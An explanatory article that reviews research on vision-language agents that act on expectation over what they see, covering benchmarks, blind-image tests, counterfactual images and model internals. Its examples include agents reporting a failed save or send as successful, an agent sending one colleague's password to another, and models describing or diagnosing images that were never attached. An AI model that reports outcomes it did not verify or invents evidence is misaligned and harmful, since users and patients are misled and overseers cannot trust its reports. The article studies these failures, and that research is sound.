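# When Multimodal Agents Act on Expectation Instead of Perception

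## Perception, expectation and how an agent combines them

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. It becomes an agent when software turns some of that text into mouse clicks, keystrokes or robot arm movements. The agent looks at a screen or camera frame, acts, and looks again. Usually the new view shows what anyone would have expected, so it makes little difference whether the agent actually used it.

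Suppose an agent edits a document and clicks Save. The next screenshot shows a notice reading "Save failed", but the agent tells its user that the file is saved. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures that involve no attacker, labels this a "state false report". It gives the similar case of an agent that announces a message went out after the email tool returned a sending failure. The benchmark evaluates the action and the later report separately, which is sensible, since the click on Save was fine and only the report was false.

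The agent may have been unable to read the notice, or it may have read it but relied on what normally happens after a click on Save. These faults need different fixes, and nobody can tell from the report alone which one occurred.

### The loop of observation, belief and action

Researchers often model an agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the true state of the environment (such as whether a file is on the disk) is hidden and the agent gets only evidence about it. The evidence at step *t* is the observation *oₜ*, such as a screenshot, a tool result or a camera frame. The agent combines this observation with its previous belief to form a new belief, an estimate of the hidden state, and uses it to choose an action. The action changes the environment, which returns the next observation. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes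 this loop and adds that many agents built on language models never write the belief down. The agent's software appends each action and observation to a transcript, and the belief is whatever the model implicitly infers from it.

The rule by which the agent picks its next action is its policy, a probability distribution over actions:

*aₜ* ~ π( · | *g*, *hₜ*, *oₜ* )

Here *g* is the instruction, *hₜ* the history of earlier observations and actions, and *oₜ* the current observation. The final message to the user also counts as an action. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula, but includes the latest observation in the history and adds a separate memory. Writing *oₜ* separately makes it easy to describe an experiment in which the instruction and history stay fixed while the observation changes from "Save failed" to "File saved".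 If the distribution hardly changes, the agent is acting on expectation, however confidently its message describes the screen.

### How an image becomes tokens

A language model works on tokens, the words and word fragments of its input, each represented by a list of numbers, and an image has to be converted to the same form. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical way to do this. Software resizes the image so that both sides are multiples of 28 pixels, then cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A vision encoder, a network trained on images, converts each patch into a list of numbers. A small connector network then merges each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token, the same size as a text token. A screenshot of 1,280 by 720 pixels yields about 1,200 visual tokens, and a small "Save failed" notice might take up ten of them.

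From there on, image and text sit in one sequence, and the model writes its output a token at a time:

P(*y* | *v*, *x*) = ∏ᵢ P(*yᵢ* | *v*, *x*, *y*₁ … *yᵢ*₋₁)

The visual tokens are *v*, the prompt text is *x*, and the output is *y*. This formula does not require *y* to depend on *v*. If the prompt and the words already written make the next word easy to guess, the model can do well in training while barely using the image.

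Tokens influence the output through attention. For each new word, the model gives every available token a weight, and the weights add up to one, so more weight on text leaves less for the image. In *When Language Overrules*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured this split in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They found that in its last two layers the average text token received about 33 times the attention of the average image token. Because image tokens are far more numerous, together they still received 54.4% of the attention.

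Such ratios are weak evidence about what drives an answer, as Wu and colleagues caution. In another model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, they found that deleting the image reduced accuracy most, from 30% to 10%, on the questions where attention was most skewed toward text. They take this to mean that the model neglects images when it needs them, but the drop also shows that the model was using those images. A few image tokens may strongly affect the answer even when they receive little attention.

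### Failures of perception, failures of fusion, and invention

Behaviour is a better guide than attention. In the Save case, one test is to give the agent only the screenshot and ask what the notice says. If it cannot answer, this is a *perception failure*, meaning that the model cannot read the fact even when nothing conflicts with it. A larger font or a sharper image may be enough to fix this.

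Suppose instead that it answers "Save failed" when asked in isolation but still reports success during the task. This is a *fusion failure*, in which the model reads the fact correctly but follows a conflicting source when both are present. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a web page. A highlighted control is labeled "Reservations" on the screen, but the researchers edited the page's underlying code to label it "Budget Truck". The model answers "Reservations" when given only the screenshot, but "Budget Truck" when also given the code. The researchers call the share of correctly read facts that go wrong in this way the Perception-Fusion Gap.

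An agent that describes a "File saved" notice when it has no screenshot at all has invented its evidence. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) distinguish this behavior, in which the model imagines the input itself, from ordinary hallucination, in which it adds false details to an input that exists. The leading models of late 2025 produced mirages more than 60% of the time, on average, when a question referred to an image that nobody had attached. A model may therefore give no sign that an upload has failed.

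Researchers disagree about how many errors come from perception and how many from fusion. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) argues from tests of four models that the missing step is binding perceived evidence to a decision. It describes the dominant explanation as the perceptual one, which attributes much apparently bad reasoning to errors in perception. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, reach a similar view by examining models' internal states. They showed ten VLMs pictures such as a blue banana, which some models call yellow. A simple classifier could recover the colour from a model's early layers about equally well whether or not the model answered correctly. How strongly the internal states registered the altered colour was only weakly correlated with the answer (0.198).

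LLaVA-v1.5-7B is one exception to this pattern, as it registered the colour more weakly in the cases it got wrong. Also, extracting a colour with a classifier does not prove that the model could have reported it, so the definition of fusion failure relies on the model's own answer to the isolated question.

### What the observation competes with

In a fusion failure, the agent gives something else more weight than the observation. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the facts available to a model by whether they are supported by the image, supported by the accompanying text, or stored in the model's parameters. Two statements conflict if they come from different sources and cannot both be true. Under this scheme, either the text or the stored knowledge could outweigh the observation.

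An agent's expectations come from its training and from text supplied alongside the image. In the training documents and recorded tasks, a click on Save is nearly always followed by a saved file. The supplied text can create the same expectation if the page's code still contains "All changes saved" from a minute ago, or if the user has written "once you've saved it, send me the link".

Expectations that compete with perception can also form during the task. For example, an agent that plans to click Save and then report completion may click and write "the file is saved" in its notes. Wang and colleagues give a good reason to treat such expectations separately. The agents in their study held no strong view about the relevant fact before acting, formed a firm but wrong one as soon as they had acted, and largely kept it when feedback arrived. The researchers call this belief inertia. The study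 used only text, so errors in visual perception cannot explain it.

These sources of expectation overlap. An expectation formed during the task often appears as text in the transcript, and it draws on training knowledge about what a Save button usually does. An experimenter can separate the sources by checking which change removes the error. One test is to correct the accompanying text and try again, and another is to start a fresh agent at the same screen with no history. If the error persists in both tests, training knowledge is the most likely cause.

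### When following the prior is right

Relying on expectation is not in itself a mistake. Suppose that one save in a hundred fails, and that the agent reads the notice correctly 95% of the time, whether the save succeeded or failed. Over 10,000 saves, 100 fail, and the agent reads "failed" on 95 of those. It also misreads 5% of the 9,900 successes as "failed", which adds 495 false readings. Only 95 of the 590 "failed" readings, about 16%, are correct. In those 590 cases, an agent that ignored the notice and assumed success would be right about five times out of six.

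If the agent instead reads correctly 99.9% of the time, the same 10,000 saves produce about 100 true readings of "failed" and about 10 false ones, so a reading of "failed" means a 91% chance of failure. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the new odds of failure by multiplying the prior odds by how much likelier a reading of "failed" is if the save failed than if it succeeded. The prior odds are 1 to 99 in both cases, and the multiplier is 19 for the less reliable reader and 999 for the more reliable one. A reading of "failed" is more likely to be true than false only when reliability is above 99%.

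The 95% case favors the prior more than most real screens would, because it assumes that every misreading of "File saved" comes out as "Save failed". A blurred success notice would more likely come out as something vague or garbled. Even a 16% chance of failure is sixteen times the starting risk, which is reason enough to open the file before telling anyone it is safe. Checking can make a large difference. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents whose stored experience described an outdated way of using a tool. Among runs that wrote something in the old way, 94 of the 97 that read the result back succeeded, compared with 1 of the 184 that did not. Across the runs with outdated experience and complete documentation, the agent replied that the task was done in 347 of the 348 failures.

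VLMs do seem to weigh sources roughly as Bayes' rule suggests, though with biases of their own. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four open models 2,765 questions, each with a passage and an image that supported different answers, and then blurred the images and scrambled the passages by degrees. They measured how far each source moved the model by itself and predicted the choice between the two answers with a short formula:

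*s* = π₀ + β_T *e*_T + β_V *e*_V

The score *s* is the log-odds of the text's answer over the image's. The term π₀ is the model's preference from the question alone, the *e* terms are the evidence from text and image, and the β terms are fixed weights for how heavily the model counts each. The researchers fitted the weights on cases with at most one degraded source and tested them on cases with both degraded. The formula accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in the fourth. A rule that followed the more confident source did clearly worse.

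On clean inputs the text carried 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, because a passage states its answer outright while an image needs interpreting. A model can therefore follow the text even when it gives the image more weight, as two of the four models did on every dataset. Barua and colleagues do not claim that any of this is optimal. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Ma and colleagues (2026) also found the expected shift, with five of six models relying more on prior knowledge as the colour in an image became harder to make out. Their estimate of the ideal Bayesian answer failed a calibration check, so how far these models depart from it is still unknown.

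Models can also make the opposite error, following the image when they should follow the prior. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five models pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour a strawberry *usually* is. The models answered more than 90% of such questions correctly with ordinary pictures, but between 18% and 56% with recoloured ones, because they reported the colour in the picture.

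An agent is therefore at fault for following its prior only when it overrides evidence that the model can demonstrably read well, on a question that this evidence ought to settle. Without the isolated reading test, an observer cannot tell whether the agent ignored evidence it could read or sensibly relied on its prior because its perception was poor.

### From answers to actions

The problem predates agents and first drew sustained attention in visual question answering (VQA), where a model answers a short question about a photograph. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) showed that a model could answer many questions in the standard dataset correctly without looking at the image. "Tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "yes" was correct for 87% of those that began "Do you see a".

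To fix this, they built a second dataset, VQA v2, from balanced pairs. For each question and image, workers looked through 24 similar images for one where the same question had a different answer. The workers found none for 22% of the questions. For example, it is hard to find an image of a banana that is not yellow. The best model tested, trained on the old data, scored 60.4% on the old questions and 54.2% on the balanced set.

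Even after balancing, the training and test questions shared the same common answers, so models could still gain by guessing them. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) re-sorted the data into VQA-CP, for "changing priors", so that the usual answer to a type of question differed between training and test. If "white" was the common answer to "What color" in training, "black" might be the common one in the test. Every model tested dropped sharply, and the design that had led on VQA v2 fell from 59.7% to 36.3%. The drop measures how much of the earlier score depended on the prior. The lower score is a poor guide to performance on ordinary photographs, where the old prior would still help.

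The paired design is still in use. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) generate pairs of images that differ in one fact, ask the same question about both, and give credit only when both answers are right. A model that ignores the images gives the same answer twice and scores zero.

Wrong answers can have more serious consequences now that models act on them. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which agents act against their instructions, their own history or what is on the screen. In one, an agent had to send workplace colleagues messages about their passwords. After finishing with Mike Chen, it tried to open the conversation with Mark Johnson, but the click did not work, and the screen still showed Mike's conversation. The agent carried on as if it had switched and sent Mark's password to Mike. Of the 64 benchmarks that Chen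 and colleagues reviewed, only 3 explicitly assess whether an agent verifies the outcome of its last action.

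## What models still answer when the image is removed

Giving a model only the screenshot shows what it can read. The opposite experiment gives it the question without the image. This is a type of ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one input. Researchers call a run with a missing or blank image a blind run. The model's answers in a blind run must come from the wording of the question and what it learned in training.

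Blind runs can measure whether a model admits that it has no image and how often it answers correctly anyway. One result doesn't determine the other, since a model may describe a nonexistent chart and get the number wrong, or describe a nonexistent X-ray and get the diagnosis right.

### Describing images that nobody attached

Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, to measure how often models point out that an image is missing. They sent each question as text with no image attached. One question was about the type of fracture visible in "this chest X-ray". GPT-5 judged the responses, and any that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a mirage. The leading models' average mirage rate on this test was more than 60%. That figure may be slightly high, because the judge did not check that a response described anything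 visual.

The made-up answers were often specific. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas license plate number and reported 98 people in a crowd. When the researchers asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Small changes to the prompt made mirages more common. Most models produced them 90% to 100% of the time when given a standard instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. Models detected the missing image more often in consumer chat apps than through programming interfaces, but this difference disappeared when the prompt included the line "Number of attachments: 1". Software that passes images to a model may add such a line automatically, so after a failed upload, a false count could contribute to the model's error.

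That line also appeared in the study's test of invented diagnoses. Without providing any images, the researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single results, but more answers named a disease than gave those two results combined. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

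The researchers tested only one model, and every prompt in this test said that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis. A more neutral prompt might lead to fewer diagnoses of disease. When asked in Phantom-0 whether a missing chest X-ray showed anything abnormal, GPT-5 said it did not. Both kinds of answer are dangerous, since an invented disease could frighten a healthy patient and an invented normal result could reassure a sick one.

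Developers can train models to admit that an image is missing. When training GPT-5, OpenAI removed important content from some requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. According to the model's system card, a safety report published at release in August 2025, OpenAI also tested models on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, with every chart removed. OpenAI classified 9% of the responses from GPT-5's reasoning version as deceptive, compared with 87% for the older o3.

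Later models did worse on a similar test. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports how often models attempted an answer without the chart. When the prompt required a strict format, such as a bare integer, the rate rose from 34.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 88.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI attributes the increase to the newer model prioritizing the format instruction over declining to answer. That can't be the full explanation, because the rate also rose from 34.1% to 54% when the format was lenient.

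Between the same two models, the rate of deception in real user traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. A model can therefore become more honest overall while getting worse at noticing a missing image. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates deception from the new model's answers to representative user conversations, and its baseline safety evaluations include no missing-image figure. If few of those conversations contain a failed upload, the estimate will barely reflect failures to notice a missing image.

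Anthropic runs a broader test of the same kind. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online digest of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the new model is less likely than previous ones to hallucinate inputs.

### How much of a benchmark score survives

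Asadi and colleagues also tested how often models answer correctly without images. They define the mirage score as a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. They computed it for four leading models on six benchmarks, three medical and three general. They removed the images without changing the prompts or telling the models. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were toward the top of that range.

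The researchers add that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the extra accuracy that images brought, which is the same as a mirage score above 50%. Their own counts from a later step suggest that this pattern has exceptions, though the counts may come from a separate run. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 of 1,042 questions correctly without images. That is 32%, against 68.8% with images, for a mirage score of 47%.

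Models can answer some questions correctly without the image because the text reveals the answer, or because one diagnosis is much more common than the others. They may also have seen the test questions during training, or learned how a benchmark's correct options tend to be worded. In line with this last possibility, Gemini-3-Pro scored higher on two medical benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark. The prompts in the main experiment named it too, which probably raised the scores without images.

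GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks tested when researchers told it that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and a reason than when they removed the image without telling it. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, the model did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. The researchers infer that a model acting as if it can see draws on patterns that it doesn't use when it knowingly guesses. This is plausible, but they tested one model and did not examine its internal states, and the request for a reason may itself have changed the answers. Benchmark builders often ask a model to guess in order to find questions that need no image. Whatever the explanation for the drop in accuracy, this method will miss some of those questions.

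Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer questions about chest X-rays from text alone. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model that cannot take in images, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test, it outscored every leading multimodal model and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned how the wording of the questions and options relates to the correct answers, which radiologists don't learn from reading X-rays. The result is strong evidence against using this benchmark to measure radiology skill, but it is not evidence that larger models ignore X-rays when they have them.

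### Correcting for lucky guesses

The mirage score is also flawed because it counts lucky guesses as retained accuracy. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Suppose a model answers 75% of them correctly with the images and 50% without them by guessing at random. Its mirage score is 50 divided by 75, or 67%, even though all its correct answers without the images were guesses.

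Ye and colleagues subtract chance from both accuracies. Their measure is chance-corrected blind retention:

ρ = (*a*_blind − *c*) / (*a*_image − *c*)

Here *a*_blind and *a*_image are the accuracies without and with the image, and *c* is the accuracy of random guessing. For multiple-choice questions, *c* is the average of one divided by the number of options, and for free-form answers *c* is zero. The measure applies only if the model beats chance with the image. In the coin-flip example, ρ is zero.

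The correction can change which benchmarks look sound. Ye and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open VLM, on BLINK, a set of visual perception questions, and on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, which pairs math problems with diagrams. The uncorrected ratios are similar, at 0.83 for BLINK and 0.85 for MathVerse, but the corrected ratios are 0.27 and 0.66. This means that without the image, the model keeps about a quarter of its above-chance accuracy on BLINK and about two thirds on MathVerse.

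These four figures also imply that, with the images, the model's accuracy was about 1.3 times chance on BLINK and about 1.8 times chance on MathVerse. The uncorrected ratio on BLINK was therefore high mostly because the model was barely better than guessing even with the images. This is also a reason for caution about ρ, since a small denominator makes it sensitive to a few lucky or unlucky answers.

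The correction lowers the mirage figures but does not eliminate them. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 four-option questions in MMMU-Pro without images, or 47.9%, compared with 76.0% with them. Its mirage score is 63%, and its chance-corrected retention is 45%, which is still high for a benchmark whose builders had already removed questions that text-only models could solve.

Chance also affects B-Clean, the remedy that Asadi and colleagues propose. They run several models without the images, delete every question that any of them answers correctly, and compare the models on the rest. With three models, this removed 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. But if three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 58% of four-option questions and 49% of five-option ones. Many of the deleted questions may therefore be good ones that a model guessed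 correctly. Running each model several times and deleting only the questions it answers correctly every time would keep more of these.

### A benchmark that blind models fail

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, ran this kind of repeated check and got a very different result. Their benchmark has 522 tasks about what an image or video implies but doesn't show, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Models write free-form answers, and human reviewers rejected about 85% of the drafted tasks. People answered 93.1% correctly. The best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them.

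Only 4 of the 522 tasks passed blind on all three attempts, which luck alone would explain. The 6.6% pass rate is about 34 correct answers per attempt, and the passes were concentrated on questions with two possible answers. If all 34 came from such questions and both answers were equally likely, there would be about 69 of these questions, and about 9 would pass all three attempts by chance.

High blind scores therefore depend on the benchmark, and careful design can avoid them. Guo and colleagues found that, on the two-way questions it passed, GPT-6 Astra chose one side and invented details to support that choice, so its low score does not mean it recognized that the image was missing.

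### Taking away an agent's screenshots

An agent uses screenshots to find its way around the interface as well as to gather evidence, so removing them affects both. Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *CogArena*, where agents take part in online psychology experiments through a web browser. The agents normally received a screenshot and a text list of the page's buttons and fields. To check whether the agents used what they saw, the researchers repeated four experiments with only the page's text.

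The four experiments were chosen for contrast. Two of them show pictures that the page text does not describe. In one, the agent judges which way a cloud of dots is moving, and in the other, it says whether it has seen a shape before. The other two experiments, on phishing emails and moral dilemmas, present everything as text. If agents used screenshots mainly to see the material, scores should have dropped sharply in the picture experiments but not in the text ones when the screenshots were removed.

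| Experiment | Material | Fall in score without screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Moving dots | pictures | 53% |
| Shape recognition | pictures | 43% |
| Phishing emails | text | 49% |
| Moral dilemmas | text | 31% (not statistically significant) |

Scores fell in all four experiments, and they fell more in the phishing experiment than in shape recognition. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that the agents depend on screenshots, but probably to orient themselves generally in the interface. The scoring fits this reading, since it combines finishing the experiment, answering accurately and showing the patterns typical of human participants. An agent that gets lost on the page can lose points on all three.

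The moving-dots experiment makes the case stronger. It had the largest fall when the screenshots were removed, but losing sight of the motion cannot explain that fall. The agents saw one still screenshot per step, and the direction of the dots is visible only across several frames, so the agents could not see it even with screenshots.

Changing only the wording of a "Save failed" notice avoids this problem, because the agent can still find its way around the interface.

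### Where the fault lies

A high blind score may result from the benchmark's questions rather than a flaw in the model. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly without images and 90 with them. It may have used all 100 images, with 70 of them confirming the answer it would have given anyway. Or it may have used an image only when the question gave no strong hint. Either way, the two scores would be the same. Asadi and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim that models never use images.

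One suggested test is to compare a model's answers with and without the image. If the answers don't change, the model is judged not to be relying on the image. This works over a varied set of images but can mislead on a single question. A model that answers "yellow" when asked about a banana in a removed image should give the same answer when it sees an ordinary banana, even if it is relying on the image.

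Questions that a model gets wrong when it guesses without the image are more revealing. B-Clean keeps only these questions, and on what remained of MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% *with* the images, below the 20% expected from random choice among five options. The model may have kept choosing the option that the wording favored, even when it had the image. With only 240 questions left, the low score could also be bad luck, or these images may be the hardest to read. To rule out both explanations, an experimenter can take many images that the model reads easily, alter each so that the usual answer becomes wrong, and check whether the model's answer changes.

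## Pictures that contradict what is usual

The Adidas logo has three stripes. Suppose an experimenter adds a fourth stripe to a photograph of an Adidas shoe and asks a model how many stripes the logo has. A model that counts the stripes will answer four, while one that recognizes the brand and recalls its logo will answer three. The edited photograph is a counterfactual image, one in which a single changed fact makes the usual answer wrong.

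### One logo in two versions

The experimenter also needs the unedited photograph, because an answer of "three" to the four-striped logo has more than one possible cause. The model may have relied on memory, or it may miss a stripe whenever it counts. Asking about both photographs makes it possible to tell these causes apart:

| Answer for three stripes | Answer for four stripes | Likely explanation |
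|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | The model used the image |
| 3 | 3 | The usual count decided the answer |
| 3 | 5 | The model miscounted the edited logo |
| 2 | 3 | The model undercounts by one |

But a model can get the original picture right by either counting or remembering, so even a perfect score on originals doesn't prove that it can count stripes. To attribute a wrong answer on the altered picture to memory rather than eyesight, the experimenter needs other evidence that the model can see the fourth stripe. The best evidence would be a correct count of four stripes on an unbranded shoe. Without that, researchers look at how well people do on the same pictures and which wrong answers the model gives.

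### How often models give the usual answer

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on this logo and many other subjects. In a first check on 66 unedited images, every model identified and counted everything correctly. On the edited images, average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of answers matched the usual version of the subject. Accuracy was about 2% for animals with an extra leg and below 1% for altered car emblems.

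The paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Its headline figure is an average across seven subject areas. One of these consists of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, half of them unmodified, and the models scored about 51% on it. Without that area, the average falls to about 11%. But some of the counting was hard. A car emblem takes up little of the picture, and a Go board has 19 lines in each direction. People working under a time limit scored between roughly 45% and 96%, so poor perception of detail could explain some of the models' errors too.

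*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) reduces this problem with a test built from 554 pairs of generated pictures. Each pair has an original and an edited version with the same background, lighting and viewpoint, and a person checked every pair. Nearly all the pairs have small counts and conspicuous changes, such as a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels. The questions are multiple choice, with the true count, the usual count and two other numbers as options.

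The 16 models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5% after seeing each picture for only a few seconds. The human scores are based on majority votes among 25 people, which hides individual mistakes, but they show that the edits are easy to see.

The models chose the usual count for 39.1% of the edited pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%. The usual count therefore made up 77% of their errors, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. The options can't explain this pattern, because the usual count also made up about 74% of errors when the models had to give a number without options.

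Alzahrani and colleagues argue that poor counting would have scattered the errors across different numbers. That is true of a model with no expectations, but a model that knows dogs have four legs should guess four when it can't make out the legs in a picture. The errors therefore show that the model based many answers on the usual count, but not that it could have read the true count from the picture.

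Accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor guide to accuracy on edited ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the edited ones right, while Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, got 64.6%. Larger models did better within most open families, but they still did worse on edited pictures than on ordinary ones.

Models were also more likely to give the usual count when a part was missing, as with a three-legged dog (about 65% of the time), than when there was an extra part (22% to 36%). If the same holds for screens, an agent is more likely to fail to notice that a confirmation is missing than that an error message has appeared.

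Counting is only one way to set a picture against expectation. In *PriVE-Bench*, a benchmark that Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, the edits also remove expected parts of objects, rearrange fashion logos and change the look of common products. In one medical task, the researchers replace the tumor region of a brain scan with the same region from a different type of MRI scan, and the model has to notice the mismatch. They classify each answer as correct, biased (meaning that it follows the usual fact) or other, and define a prior-following error rate:

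PFER = biased answers / all scored answers

For GPT-5, 46.7% of answers about edited images were correct, 51.3% were biased and 2.0% were neither. The eight models' error rates ranged from 51.0% to 68.6%. Counting had the highest average error rate, at 77.9%.

These rates are higher than normal use would produce, because the prompts deliberately mention the usual fact before asking about the picture. Training knowledge and the supplied text therefore both favor the usual answer, and their effects can't be separated from these results. The small share of "other" answers is also less informative than it looks, because a model that commits to a wrong answer on a yes-or-no question can only give the biased one.

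| Study | Models | Correct, ordinary images | Correct, edited images | Usual answer, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | 5 | 100% | 17.1% | 75.7% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | 16 | 91.6% | 49.5% | 39.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 8 | 74.5% | 37.6% | 58.8% |

The three studies differ too much in their questions and models for the table to show a trend over time. In all three, accuracy falls sharply when the usual answer is wrong, and most of the new errors are the usual answer.

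### What strengthens or weakens the pull

Vo and colleagues suspected that an object's surroundings prompt the model to recall the usual fact. When they removed the backgrounds, average accuracy rose by 21 percentage points to 38.14%, and the share of usual answers fell by 41 points. Accuracy rose by only about half as much as the usual answers fell, which suggests that removing the background weakened the expectation, but the models often still couldn't count the parts and gave a different wrong number. This was clearest for o4-mini, whose usual answers fell by 45 points while its accuracy rose by 12.

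Alzahrani and colleagues tried something similar by blurring everything except the parts to be counted, but accuracy rose by only 4.3 points. One likely reason for the difference is that Vo and colleagues also cropped some of their images, which can make a small emblem easier to see. Blurring leaves the counted parts at their original size. It also often leaves the subject recognizable, since a leg or a feather is enough to suggest a bird.

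Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference in *CounterCount*, so the models must have recalled the usual count after recognizing the subject in the picture. In another test, Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name above the image, which lowered accuracy by 4.5 points.

Warnings helped models slightly. In tests by Vo and colleagues, telling models to answer only from what was visible added 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check added 2.7. In *CounterCount*, telling models that some images were altered and that they should count only what they saw raised accuracy from 49.5% to 53.8%. People did equally well with and without this warning.

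Examples had a larger effect, but it is harder to interpret. Vo and colleagues showed two models labeled pictures of a four-legged animal and a five-legged one, and hinted that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%. However, about three quarters of the test animals had five legs, so the model could have improved this much by copying "five" from the example. With the same help, o4-mini gave the usual count in 13% of its answers, down from 97%, but only 8% of its answers were correct, so at least for this model, overcoming the expectation was not enough to produce the right count.

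Accuracy also rose for seven of the eight models when Sun and colleagues showed the original and edited images side by side, without saying which was which. GPT-5 gained 7.8 points. Crops and zoomed views had mixed results.

An expectation can even come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell, and asked models how many marks that cell contained. The models were right 22% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers were the number that fit the surrounding pattern. The researchers invented the grids, so the models could not have memorized the answers in training.

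### How a model can encode a fact and still answer from memory

The unusual fact in a picture has to pass through several stages of processing before it can affect the model's answer. Researchers have looked for the stage where the model's expectation overrides it.

Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish pictures of four-legged and five-legged mammals using the output of the vision encoder in LLaVA-OneVision, a small open VLM. The classifier was right 95.26% of the time. The complete model uses the same encoder but was right only 49.71% of the time, no better than chance, because it answered "four" for nearly every picture. The researchers conclude that the encoder's output contains information about the fifth leg and that the language model overrides it.

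This argument has a weakness. The researchers made the five-legged animals by editing four-legged ones, so the classifier may have learned to detect traces of the editing. It was also trained on thousands of labeled examples, and may extract information that the model itself cannot readily use, as with the altered colors that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues recovered from early layers.

*Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) compares how strongly three open models favor the answer from the picture and the answer from memory at each of their later layers. A model normally converts its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, into word probabilities only after the final layer. The paper uses early decoding, which applies the same conversion to the layers before it.

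One study used pictures of recolored objects, such as a blue strawberry, and objects of reversed size, such as a fly larger than a strawberry. When the question was what color *most* strawberries are, the usual color gained probability first, and in many cases the color in the picture overtook it in the model's last layers. When the question was about *this* strawberry, the color in the picture was ahead by the middle layers, though the usual color still gained a little afterward. Both answers were therefore present inside the model, and the question affected which one became more probable.

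To test whether these activations actually control the answer, the researchers changed them. They showed the model each edited picture with both questions, recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, and averaged the difference:

*s* = mean( *h*_this − *h*_most )

Here *h*_this and *h*_most are the activations for the two questions, and *s* is a steering vector that points from the general fact toward the picture. The researchers added *s* to the activations at several layers while the model processed a question. Where the model had been giving the usual answer, this switched 92.5% of color answers and 74.6% of size answers to what the picture showed. Steering in the opposite direction, from picture to memory, worked in only about 53% of color cases and 42% of size cases.

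This is stronger evidence than a classifier provides, because the intervention changes the model's answer. The same vector was used for every picture, so it could not have supplied the particular color. The information needed for the correct answer must already have been available in the model in a usable form.

But these models seldom needed the help. When asked about the object in the picture, they named its color correctly for 82% to 84% of the edited pictures, compared with 82% to 87% of the ordinary ones. Most of the remaining errors were arguable choices between similar shades, such as gold and yellow. As in the study by Lietzow and colleagues, the larger problem was that the models reported the picture's color when asked what color is usual.

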